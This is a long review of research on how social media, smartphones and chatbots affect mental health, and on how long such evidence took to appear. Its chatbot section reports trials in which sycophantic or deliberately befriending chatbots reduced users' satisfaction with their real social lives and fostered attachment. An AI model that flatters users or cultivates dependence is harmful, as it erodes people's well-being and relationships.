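HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reports Meta's reply that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The complaint about a media narrative could describe a real flaw. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after a week away because they expect to. Allcott and colleagues gave their control group a week off partly to limit this problem.

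But a possible flaw is a reason to run a better trial, and Meta was helping with one that same autumn. Mercury's findings also point in the same direction as the published experiments. The quoted sentence gives no effect size or margin of error, so it doesn't show how large the effect was or how much expectations distorted it. The filings present one side's case in a lawsuit, and the lawyers chose which internal messages to quote.

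### The dispute over teenagers

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation* (2024), is the most prominent advocate of the view that social media has seriously harmed a generation. In spring 2026, he and his colleagues set out seven lines of evidence in *The Case Against Social Media*, an article in his newsletter, After Babel. It appeared two weeks after juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable in cases about harm to young people.

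Haidt and his colleagues treat whether social media is a dangerous product for children as a separate question from whether it has harmed whole populations. To show that it is dangerous, they rely heavily on testimony from young people, parents, teachers and clinicians, and on internal company documents. In Meta's own research, for example, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. One can know that such advances are harmful without a comparison group. To assess whether the platforms have raised rates of depression, Haidt and his colleagues turn to four kinds of academic study.

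The largest group of studies is surveys taken at one point in time. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, depression was about twice as common among those on social media for at least five hours a day as among those on it for less than an hour. Among girls the ratio was 2.65. Other studies follow teenagers over time, and in several of them heavier use predicted later symptoms. Both kinds of study are open to confounding.

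Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence that social media causes harm. Haidt and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Burnell and others, which pooled 32 experiments and found that cutting down on social media reduced symptoms such as depression and anxiety. They describe the participants in such experiments as young adults, so the results are weaker evidence about other ages. For effects on whole populations, they rely on natural experiments in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, where young people's mental health worsened as fast internet connections spread. Fast internet also brings games, video and other online activities, so these studies can't isolate the effect of social media.

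Sceptics point out that the average association is small and that the experiments are inconsistent. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, argued that researchers had searched for large effects and found mostly small or mixed ones, and that troubled teenagers may use social media more because they are troubled. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

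In a 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Burnell and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later, probably because the two meta-analyses pooled different trials and outcomes. In *The Kids Are All Right Online*, Ferguson (2026) also criticizes graphs that show teenagers' symptoms rising alongside smartphones and social media. He argues that such graphs often cover a conveniently short run of years, and that rates of mental illness rise and fall for reasons nobody can identify.

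Some of this disagreement comes from describing similar data in different ways. Suppose that 10% of teenagers are heavy users, and that 20% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of other teenagers. Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed, yet heavy use explains only about 0.9% of the variation in who is depressed, because most depressed teenagers are not heavy users and most heavy users are not depressed. The first figure sounds alarming and the second trivial, but both describe the same data, and neither shows what caused the depression.

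Haidt and colleagues also argue that their critics' averages over all screen use, all outcomes and both sexes can hide a strong link between heavy social media use and depression in girls. This is a fair criticism of a study that counts email and Instagram as the same kind of screen use. But splitting the data into many subgroups will produce a strong association somewhere by chance, so pre-registration matters here too.

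In June 2026, *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) added evidence on age from a long-running Australian study. The paper used annual surveys of about 1,200 Melbourne children, who had joined the study in 2012, to examine how social media use at ages 12 to 18 related to later mental health. According to EducationHQ's *Social media most harmful for younger adolescents, landmark study reveals*, it found small increases in problems among both boys and girls, with the strongest link in girls aged 12 and 13.

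The increases were small, which fits the sceptics' view, but largest among young girls, which fits Haidt's. Nobody assigned the children to use social media, so part of the link may reflect whatever led some 12-year-old girls to use it heavily.

A trial that kept some children off social media for years could settle much of this, but Haidt and colleagues note that researchers do not run one for ethical reasons. The experiments on adults cannot replace it, because the disputed claim is about using Instagram during puberty.

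### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. This is in effect the first attempt to withdraw social media from a whole country's children, so studying it could in principle measure spillovers between children. The rule applies only to accounts, so it is not a complete ban. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) point out in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* that a 14-year-old may still watch YouTube without an account.

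The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is running a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the first results, comparing surveys of 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, taken just before the rule began and about three months afterwards. The share of children with at least one restricted account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Sleep quality, self-esteem, well-being and psychological distress did not change.

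These results provide almost no evidence about whether social media harms children, because so few children lost their accounts. Suppose losing an account improved a child's mental health by 0.1 SD, more than either 2020 trial found. Account ownership fell by about 10 percentage points, so average mental health across all children would improve by 0.01 SD, far too little to detect in a survey of 803. Among children who still had accounts, the most common explanation was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

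A smaller study, led by a team at the University of Newcastle in Australia, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same three months and had similar results. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

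The older teenagers serve as a comparison group because the rule does not cover them. If use was rising among all teenagers that season, a slight fall at 14 and 15 is a bigger change than it looks. The regulator's survey has no such group in its three-month results, so other changes between November and April could also explain its findings. For example, children reported doing more homework, which the regulator suggests may be because the first survey ran into the summer holidays.

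Some social effects may be appearing before changes in use. The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought those without it were missing out. The eSafety Commissioner cautions that publicity about the rule may explain these shifts better than lost accounts do. The share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which suggests that parents' reports will become a less reliable measure of children's use.

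Ferguson's article says that the ban didn't work. That may be true of its enforcement so far, but one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, thought it was too early to say the policy had failed. The expert wanted long-term evidence on mental health, sleep and self-harm. The regulator scheduled further surveys at 6, 12 and 24 months, the last for late 2027.

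### Which interval took the time

The four intervals of the lag look very different from one study to the next.

| Exposure | Until an effect developed | Until it was in recorded data | From data to estimate | From estimate to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook at colleges, from 2004 | A few semesters at most | Months | About 16 years | None, counting the 2021 draft |
| Facebook for everyone, from 2006 | Unknown | Up to 9 years, until Tromholt's trial | Under a year or so | Included in the previous interval |
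| Instagram, from 2010 | Unknown | Up to 10 years, until the 2020 trial | Up to 4 years and 5 months | Included in the previous interval |
| Facebook, in Project Mercury | Unknown | Up to 14 years, until the 2020 study | Months, according to the filings | About 5 years |

The data the college study needed for a first comparison existed by spring 2005, when many colleges still lacked Facebook. The economists circulated their draft sixteen years later. The journal put the article online in July 2022, according to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study finds evidence of Facebook’s negative impact on mental health*. The draft had been public for eleven months by then.

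Instagram's delay came earlier in the process. Allcott and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to estimate the effect of Instagram specifically, so no experiment had produced the data in the ten years after the app launched in October 2010. Analysis and publication then took more than four years. The table combines these two stages because outsiders can't tell how long each took.

Project Mercury is the only case in which the bottleneck was the last interval, which outsiders could not have shortened by working faster. If the filings are accurate, Meta had a result in 2020, and the public learned of it because school districts sued.

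The table has no row for teenagers because the two sides disagree about whether anyone has produced a credible estimate. Haidt and colleagues would accept the natural experiments on fast internet, but the sceptics would not. Australia's final survey is due seventeen years after Instagram's launch, and it will help only if the platforms have removed enough accounts by then for an effect to be detectable.

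## Smartphones: an exposure that could not be isolated

Because Facebook opened college by college, economists could compare students who had the site with students who didn't. The iPhone's release offered no similar comparison, because anyone who could afford the phone could buy one starting in June 2007. Early buyers tended to be younger and richer than other people, and age and income are both related to mental health.

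A smartphone also combines many exposures. The same device carries social media, games, video, maps and messages from parents, and it can keep someone awake at night whichever of these they are using. Social media was spreading in the same years, and statistical adjustment does not reliably separate its effects from the phone's. Adjusting for social media use may remove part of the phone's effect, since the phone lets people use Instagram in bed. Without that adjustment, a researcher may attribute Instagram's effects to the phone.

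Among children, non-owners soon become too few and too unusual to serve as a comparison group. *Smartphones and children's mental health* (Veramendi, 2026) reports that in late 2024 four in ten British children aged 8 or 9 had their own smartphone, rising to 58% at age 10 and 89% at age 11. Most published studies compare heavier and lighter users at one moment, or compare whole populations. For that reason, *Smartphone use and mental health* (Weiss and Bonell, 2025) calls the evidence for a causal link between the two weak.

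### The argument from timing

The best-known case against smartphones is that teenagers in several countries became more depressed from about 2012, just as most of them were getting phones. Hendrick's *Banning Phones* cites the psychologist Jean Twenge's analysis of an American school survey, in which depression rose by 74% (13 percentage points) among girls and 56% (8 points) among boys between 2012 and 2019. This implies that the rate among girls went from about 18% to 31%. In England, hospital admissions for self-harm at ages 10 to 14 rose from 124 to 307 per 100,000 in the decade after 2011/12. *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) reports that hospital diagnoses of self-harm and attempted suicide at ages 15 to 19 in Spain increased fivefold for girls and fourfold for boys between 2012 and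 2019.

These figures count against phones only if the rise is real and not a change in what people report or doctors record. Self-harm admissions are better evidence than questionnaires, but they still depend on how hospitals record cases. American hospitals changed their diagnostic coding system in October 2015 and Spanish hospitals in 2016, in the middle of the period in question. Suicide figures depend less on coding, and in the United Kingdom the rate among females aged 10 to 24 rose from 1.8 to 3.3 per 100,000 between 2012 and 2018. That rise would be hard to attribute entirely to record-keeping.

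In one much-quoted English series, the rate of probable mental disorders at ages 8 to 16 rose from 12.5% in 2017 to 20.3% in 2023. The series starts after most teenagers had phones and spans the pandemic, so it provides little evidence about 2012. The American series is more useful here because most of its rise came before the pandemic.

Attributing the rise in self-harm to smartphones requires ruling out everything else that changed in those years. The financial crisis is one candidate, since unemployment appears to worsen mental health, but Spanish unemployment fell after 2013 while self-harm kept rising. Heavier pressure at school, less unsupervised play and a greater willingness to admit distress are harder to rule out, because nobody has a good yearly measure of them. Streaming television is another possibility. Netflix and HBO became widely available in Spain in 2015, and Arenas-Arroyo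 and colleagues cite a correlational study in which American teenage suicides rose by 28.9% in the month after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a girl's suicide.

Finally, the pattern should appear wherever teenagers got phones. Well-being among the young has fallen in dozens of countries, but not everywhere. In South Korea's Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the share of secondary school pupils reporting depressive feelings fell from about a third in 2011 to about a quarter in 2015, as smartphones became normal there. Across the European Union, the suicide rate at ages 15 to 19 also fell during the 2010s. Korean teenagers were already heavy internet users, so perhaps the phone changed less for them. Even so, the exceptions mean that phones do not reliably produce a visible rise in depression or suicide, and that other influences are strong enough to hide or mimic their effect.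 National trends cannot show much more than this, but comparing places within one country that got connected at different times would help.

### Broadband and mobile internet

Italy's broadband rollout allowed such a comparison. ADSL, an early form of broadband that ran over ordinary telephone lines, reached towns near a major telephone exchange sooner because the operator had to lay optical fibre between the exchange and the town. Engineers had chosen the exchange sites long before the internet, when the distance made no difference to residents. *Lost in the net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared how psychiatric diagnoses in hospitals changed in near and distant towns once broadband arrived. It found that access raised mental disorders by 0.08 standard deviations among people born between 1985 and 1995, with no effect on those born in the previous decade.

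The method fails if mental health in towns near an exchange was going to get worse anyway. The working-paper version, *Lost in the Net?* (2022), includes a good check on this, finding that distance from an exchange did not predict any change in diagnoses in towns that still had no ADSL. Compulsory admissions and self-harm also rose with access, which greater awareness of mental illness would not easily explain.

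But this is evidence about the internet, and much of the exposure came through a family computer. The working paper found similar effects for 3G, the mobile network that made smartphones useful, and concluded that the type of connection did not matter. That conclusion goes too far, because the economists predicted 3G coverage largely from distance to the same exchanges, so towns well placed for one connection were usually well placed for the other.

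*The effect of broadband Internet on the gender gap in mental health* (Golin, 2022) applies the same general idea to German adults, and *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026) applies it to American teenagers. The Spanish study measures the effect of faster internet, because it used the uneven spread of fibre, which mostly replaced slower broadband. *3G Internet and Human Capital Development* (Jain and Stemper, 2023) comes closest to studying smartphones. It matches maps of 3G coverage to results from an international test of 15-year-olds.

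| Place | Connection | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | ADSL, 2001–2011 | Mental disorders up 0.08 SD in those born 1985–1995 | Donati and colleagues |
| Germany | Broadband | Worse mental health in women, mainly aged 17–30; no effect in men | Golin |
| Spain | Fibre, 2007–2019 | Diagnoses at ages 15–19 up 13.3% per SD of fibre use, all of it among girls | Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues |
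| United States | Broadband, 2009–2019 | Suicidal thoughts up 9.3–16.5% per SD of access, mostly among girls | Churchill and Johnson |
| 82 countries | 3G, 2000–2018 | Sense of belonging and ease of making friends down 0.09–0.16 SD | Jain and Stemper |

The agreement on young people, and mostly on girls and young women, is more persuasive than any single row of the table. However, ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2024), from an American technology policy think tank, describes a contrary result from a study by Kathryn Johnson and Claudia Persico, in which counties that gained broadband between 2000 and 2008 had fewer suicides. Johnson is also an author of the later American study, so the conflicting results don't come from opposing groups of researchers. The earlier paper covers years before most people had social media or a smartphone, and it looks at economic growth as well as well-being. Broadband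 may have helped adults find work and later harmed teenagers.

Even the 3G study cannot isolate the effect of having a smartphone. Coverage raised the share of 15-year-olds with a smartphone at home by 10 percentage points. If those additional teenagers accounted for the whole loss of belonging, each would have lost an implausibly large 0.9 to 1.6 SD, so 3G must also have affected teenagers who already had a phone or whose friends did. Coverage also raised the share using social media daily by 17 percentage points, so the result mixes the effect of having a phone with the effect of what people did on it. The test data show only whether each school is in a village, town, city or large city, not its exact location, and the study has no measure of depression.

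### Two weeks without mobile internet

A trial can separate the effects of a phone's internet connection from the effects of everything else about its owner. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32. Participants agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on the phone for two weeks. They could still call, text, and go online on a laptop. Half started at once, and the others started two weeks later.

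Average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day in the first group and barely changed in the waiting group. Mental health, well-being and sustained attention improved in the first group, and in the waiting group only after its own turn came. The attention result does not depend on self-reports, because it came from a computer task in which people press a key for pictures of cities and hold back for mountains.

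The headline effect on mental health, 0.56, can't be compared directly with the Facebook effects, though the number is six times larger. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of the changes, whereas the Facebook studies used the spread of scores. Recalculated from the trial's published averages, the first group's gain over the waiting group was about 0.4 SD. That is still very large, and larger than one would expect when only 119 of the 467 people (25.5%) kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days.

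Participants' expectations probably explain some of the effect. They knew that the study was about smartphones and well-being, 83% of them wanted to cut down, and those waiting had no substitute treatment from which to expect a benefit. The main analysis included people who ignored the block but excluded the third of participants who did not finish all the surveys. Castelo and colleagues mention most of these limits. Their comparison with antidepressants deserves little weight because drug trials give the control group a placebo. The study gives credible evidence of the effect's direction but much weaker evidence of its size.

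The trial does not show which phone activity caused the harm. Without mobile internet, people exercised more, spent more time outdoors and with others, and slept slightly more, but these changes could have come from losing social media, news and video all at once.

### Phone bans in schools

School phone bans reach the age group that the trial missed, and because they cover whole schools, studies of them can capture spillovers between pupils. But the bans restrict phone use only at school. The SMART Schools study in England, *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (2025), compared 1,227 pupils at 20 restrictive and 10 permissive schools. Well-being was 0.05 SD lower at the restrictive schools (95% confidence interval from 0.23 lower to 0.12 higher), so a benefit as large as the Facebook effects remains possible. The schools may also have differed before they chose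 their policies.

*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design. It followed American schools that adopted lockable phone pouches, which pupils carry but cannot open until the end of the day, and compared them with similar schools without pouches. Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Pupils' well-being fell by about 0.2 SD in the first year, but by the second year after adoption it was 0.16 SD higher than it would otherwise have been. Researchers who stopped after a year would have concluded that the pouches were harmful. The second-year estimate is less certain because it relies on schools that adopted pouches early, which may differ from the rest.

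*Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* (Saffer, 2026) found no improvement in teenagers' mental health in the 21 American states enforcing bans in autumn 2025, but its data end that year, within the period when the pouch study found a decline. Researchers have had longer to study bans in Norway. According to Veramendi's summary, bans there left average mental health unchanged but reduced bullying among both sexes and girls' use of psychological care.

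Effects on learning have been tiny. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, reports that a Harvard study of phone pouches found that test scores rose by 0.0087 SD. The earlier pouch study ruled out average gains above about 0.008 SD, so the two results barely conflict. News coverage nevertheless presented the Harvard result as a success.

Veramendi's own study comes closest to testing what happens when a child has no smartphone at all. Since 2024 a British parents' campaign, Smartphone Free Childhood, has asked families to promise together not to give a child a smartphone before 14. Veramendi took 329 English primary schools where at least 20% of families had signed and compared them with similar schools where fewer than 5% had. In the 329 schools, recorded social, emotional and mental health needs fell by about 8% relative to the comparison schools,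 and disability benefit claims for children's psychiatric conditions fell by 6% in their areas. Adult depression in those areas did not change, and neither did recorded autism, so a general improvement there is a less likely explanation.

The effect is large enough to warrant caution. If a fifth of families signed and only their children benefited, those children's needs would have had to fall by about 40%, even though many were too young to have a phone. Either classmates benefited too, or parents who organise against phones also changed other things. Veramendi acknowledges the second possibility. Schools also have wide discretion over which pupils they record as needing support, though not over the benefit claims.

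### The lag since the iPhone

The earliest randomised estimate of the effects of smartphone use itself appears to be a German trial published in 2022, fifteen years after the iPhone's launch. It told some people to give up their smartphones for a week, some to use them an hour less each day and some to carry on as usual. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, a later study of the same question, says that the first two groups both reported less depression and anxiety, and that four months later the benefits were stronger among those who had only cut down. It criticises the trial for relying on participants' own reports of their phone use. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, self-reporting casts more doubt on how much they cut down than on whether cutting down helped.

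If detection requires a study that measured compliance, it came with Castelo and colleagues in February 2025, 17 years and 8 months after the launch. The lag is longer for children. Veramendi's estimate, which the paper describes as the first of its kind for delaying ownership, came out in July 2026, nineteen years after the launch. If other researchers do not accept that estimate, the lag for children has not ended.

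Nobody has credibly measured the effect of having a smartphone throughout adolescence, because the trials lasted weeks, involved adults and took away something those adults had used for years. The effect of the device apart from its apps is also unknown. So is the effect of smartphones on suicide, which is too rare for a trial to measure. At the United Kingdom's 2018 rate for girls and young women, a group of 100,000 would have about three suicides a year.

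## Chatbots: the evidence four years after ChatGPT

Researchers began running large trials of chatbots much sooner than they had for social media or smartphones. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by its fourth anniversary at least six randomised trials had reported how chatbots affect loneliness, mood or social lives. The smallest had 296 participants and the largest 12,365, and none lasted much longer than a month. Their results seem to conflict because they made different comparisons. Some compared one kind of chatbot with another, while others asked people to use chatbots more or to give them up.

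### Nine kinds of conversation

Fang and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, released their trial in March 2025, two years and four months after ChatGPT's launch. They randomly assigned 981 participants to use a chatbot for four weeks in one of three ways: typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. This 3×3 design produced nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

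None of the assigned conditions had a statistically significant effect. Comparisons of typing with one of the voices had about 327 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 SD, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. Large differences between these kinds of chatbot are therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed one as small as the Facebook effects. Participants also had light exposure, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

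Participants who used the chatbot for longer had worse outcomes on all four measures, whichever condition they were in. Much of the press coverage concentrated on this finding, but it does not come from the randomised comparison. Participants were randomly assigned to type or talk, but they chose how long to use the chatbot.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial loneliness, which removes part of the problem. But a short questionnaire measures loneliness imprecisely, so two people with the same starting score may not be equally lonely. The lonelier one may both use the chatbot more and score worse four weeks later. The adjustment also doesn't account for events during the month, such as an illness that leaves someone lonelier and with more time for ChatGPT. Researchers would have to assign the number of minutes at random to find out whether longer use causes loneliness.

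### Attachment without any benefit

In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT launched, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial that varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its users. The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the pattern made the chatbot joke, express feelings and show interest in the user, and subtracting it made the chatbot formal. The researchers could adjust the behaviour in small steps, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

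The 2,028 British participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People found the friendly versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Users of the friendly versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in having an AI companion in future. Users were most attached to a moderately friendly chatbot and less attached to a very friendly one. By the study's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was close to the moderate level.

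Friendliness made no difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimate was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect over a month. The people with formal versions were also talking to a chatbot, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of chatbot use itself.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Those who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the politics group had improved, while the personal group had not changed. This suggests that personal conversations missed a benefit more than they caused direct harm, although the researchers did not randomise people between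 the month-long study and the single conversation.

Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because over the month they missed the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a formal one. Epidemiologists usually express the risk of illness or death this way, but the outcome here is a pattern in survey answers, and the trial was too short to show whether the people with that pattern came to any harm.

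### Surveys and forum posts

The largest American survey on the question, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, came out in January 2026. It compared heavier and lighter AI users among 20,847 people surveyed in April and May 2025. According to Essence, it linked heavier use to “modest increases” in depressive symptoms, mostly among people who used AI for personal purposes. The word “increases” is misleading because the researchers did not observe anyone becoming more depressed.

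Four months later, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, used three waves of a national survey to imitate a randomised trial. They compared the later symptoms of people who were similar at the start but differed in how often they used AI. People who used AI several times a week or more did not go on to have worse depressive symptoms. A link in a single survey but none over time is what one would expect if depressed people turn to AI more often. But the three waves spanned less than seven months, which is short if harm takes a year to develop, and Perlis and colleagues do not rule out harm to vulnerable people.

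Studies of companion chatbots, which companies design as friends or partners, find more signs of harm. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 people on the discussion site Reddit who had written phrases such as “my Replika”. The study compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. Its comparison groups were similar Reddit users, including people who wrote about ChatGPT or voice assistants. After joining, Replika users wrote more about grief and more in ways associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

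The grief result suggests a problem with the study's design. Someone may join a companion forum because a partner has died, in which case the death explains both their use of Replika and their sadder posts. Matching people on their earlier posts cannot control for an event that happened just as they joined. The date of someone's first post is also not the date they first used the chatbot, and people may write more openly about loneliness in a forum where others do.

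An earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covered 1,131 Character.AI users, some of whom also shared their chats. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use chatbots mainly for company. Those who did so had lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbots intensively and told them a lot about themselves. Stanford (2026) announced the result as showing that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. The data don't support such a strong claim, because people who already felt worse may have had more to confide.

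The team's year-long follow-up, described earlier, gives some reason for doubt. Among people still using the site, those who had used it more intensively at the start had almost the same well-being a year later as lighter users who had started with the same well-being. The difference was 0.02 SD, with an interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher. The only link was through how intensively people were using the site at the time of the second survey, when the researchers also measured well-being, and it was small (0.06 SD).

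### Chatbots compared with people

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

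With about 99 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations, so the chatbot may have helped or harmed slightly. The result is also weak evidence about people who have nobody to text. Still, the trial is a useful check on claims that chatbots relieve loneliness, because the journal group shows how much students' loneliness would have changed with just a trivial daily task and a few more weeks at university.

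*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Participants discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot (one that affirms and flatters users), a neutral one or a challenging one, or had no assigned chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD lower. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

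They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being easily understood by a chatbot made conversations with people feel harder by comparison. In a separate experiment, participants tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so letting users pick the style would probably not solve the problem.

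The trial was likely to produce a larger effect than ordinary use. Its discussion topics involved questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where agreement could do the most damage. The researchers also used a second pass to strip affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which made it more restrained than an ordinary chatbot. They preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory.

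### The French trial

In France, a January 2026 survey by the research institute CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23% of people under 40 had an AI as a psychological supporter, friend or romantic partner. Such relationships were more common among people who felt lonely or distressed, but a survey cannot show whether the feelings or the relationships came first.

A French trial planned for the same winter had a target of 10,000 people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 SD, and ended up with 12,365, according to Fortune (2026). Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. People assigned to the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the others.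 They also became more isolated by objective measures, which the published plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), defined as meals eaten alone and meetings with friends or relatives.

This is the best evidence so far that some chatbot use makes people lonelier. The comparison group was not asked to talk to a chatbot, the sample was very large, and the economists chose which outcomes to measure before the data arrived. They had also not committed to expecting harm, since their plan gave reasons why daily conversations might help people sort out their feelings as well as reasons why the conversations might encourage brooding.

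The result could be due mostly to brooding rather than to AI. Someone who has to discuss their worries every day for a month might feel worse even if they wrote about them in a diary, and the trial had no diary group. The trial also measured the effect of asking people to have these conversations, which many participants might never have chosen to have. People who seek out a chatbot in a bad week may benefit more. With more than 12,000 participants, even a small effect can be statistically clear.

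By contrast, trials of chatbots built to improve mental health suggest that they help. In autumn 2024, researchers gave some of 486 undergraduates at three American institutions a well-being app that used generative AI, and put the rest on a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported better mood, more resilience and less loneliness. A pooled analysis of 14 randomised trials of generative AI chatbots, with 6,314 participants, found an average effect size of 0.30 in favour of the chatbots. The confidence interval began at 0.004, so the true average could be close to zero.

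Comparing a treatment with a waiting list makes it look more effective, because people on the list have no reason to expect improvement. But the two sets of results need not conflict. A chatbot that leads someone through short exercises is a different product from one that will discuss a family quarrel for as long as they like, and most people who turn to AI for support use the second kind. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of their participants, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used an AI designed for companionship.

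### Two weeks without AI

The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, appeared in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch. It randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The one-day group was the comparison group, and its members also knew they were in a study about giving up AI. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services' web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

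Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Giving up AI still reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the one-day group. Participants who gave it up also had more contact with people in person (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD), with no detectable change in working hours. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. However, 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

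Emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly, but this does not prove that they were unaffected. Two weeks after the trial ended, the emotional state of participants who had given up AI was 0.08 SD better than that of the others. This difference is slightly larger than the effect of leaving Facebook, but in a sample this small it could easily be due to chance.

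The loneliness result is also not very secure. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The researchers did not adjust the loneliness and emotional state results for multiple testing because they had registered a separate prediction for each. Adjusting for just two tests would raise the loneliness p-value to about 0.056. They also changed their main statistical model after registering the plan, although they report that the original model gave similar estimates.

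Dropout is a bigger worry. By the end of the two weeks, 86% of the fourteen-day group but only 74% of the one-day group were still answering surveys. Money probably explains much of the gap, since the fourteen-day group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71. If the one-day participants who dropped out were less lonely than those who stayed, the study would overstate how much giving up AI reduces loneliness. To produce the whole effect, the extra dropouts in the one-day group would have had to be roughly 0.7 SD less lonely than those who stayed. That is a large difference, but a smaller one could produce part of the effect.

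At a follow-up two weeks later, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 SD. By then only 76% of the fourteen-day group and 66% of the one-day group were still taking part, so this larger figure is less reliable than the first.

The participants were also paid volunteers. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and invited 1,250, all of whom were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who depended on AI for work, or was very attached to it, would probably have refused, so the average effect among all users could be larger or smaller than the one measured.

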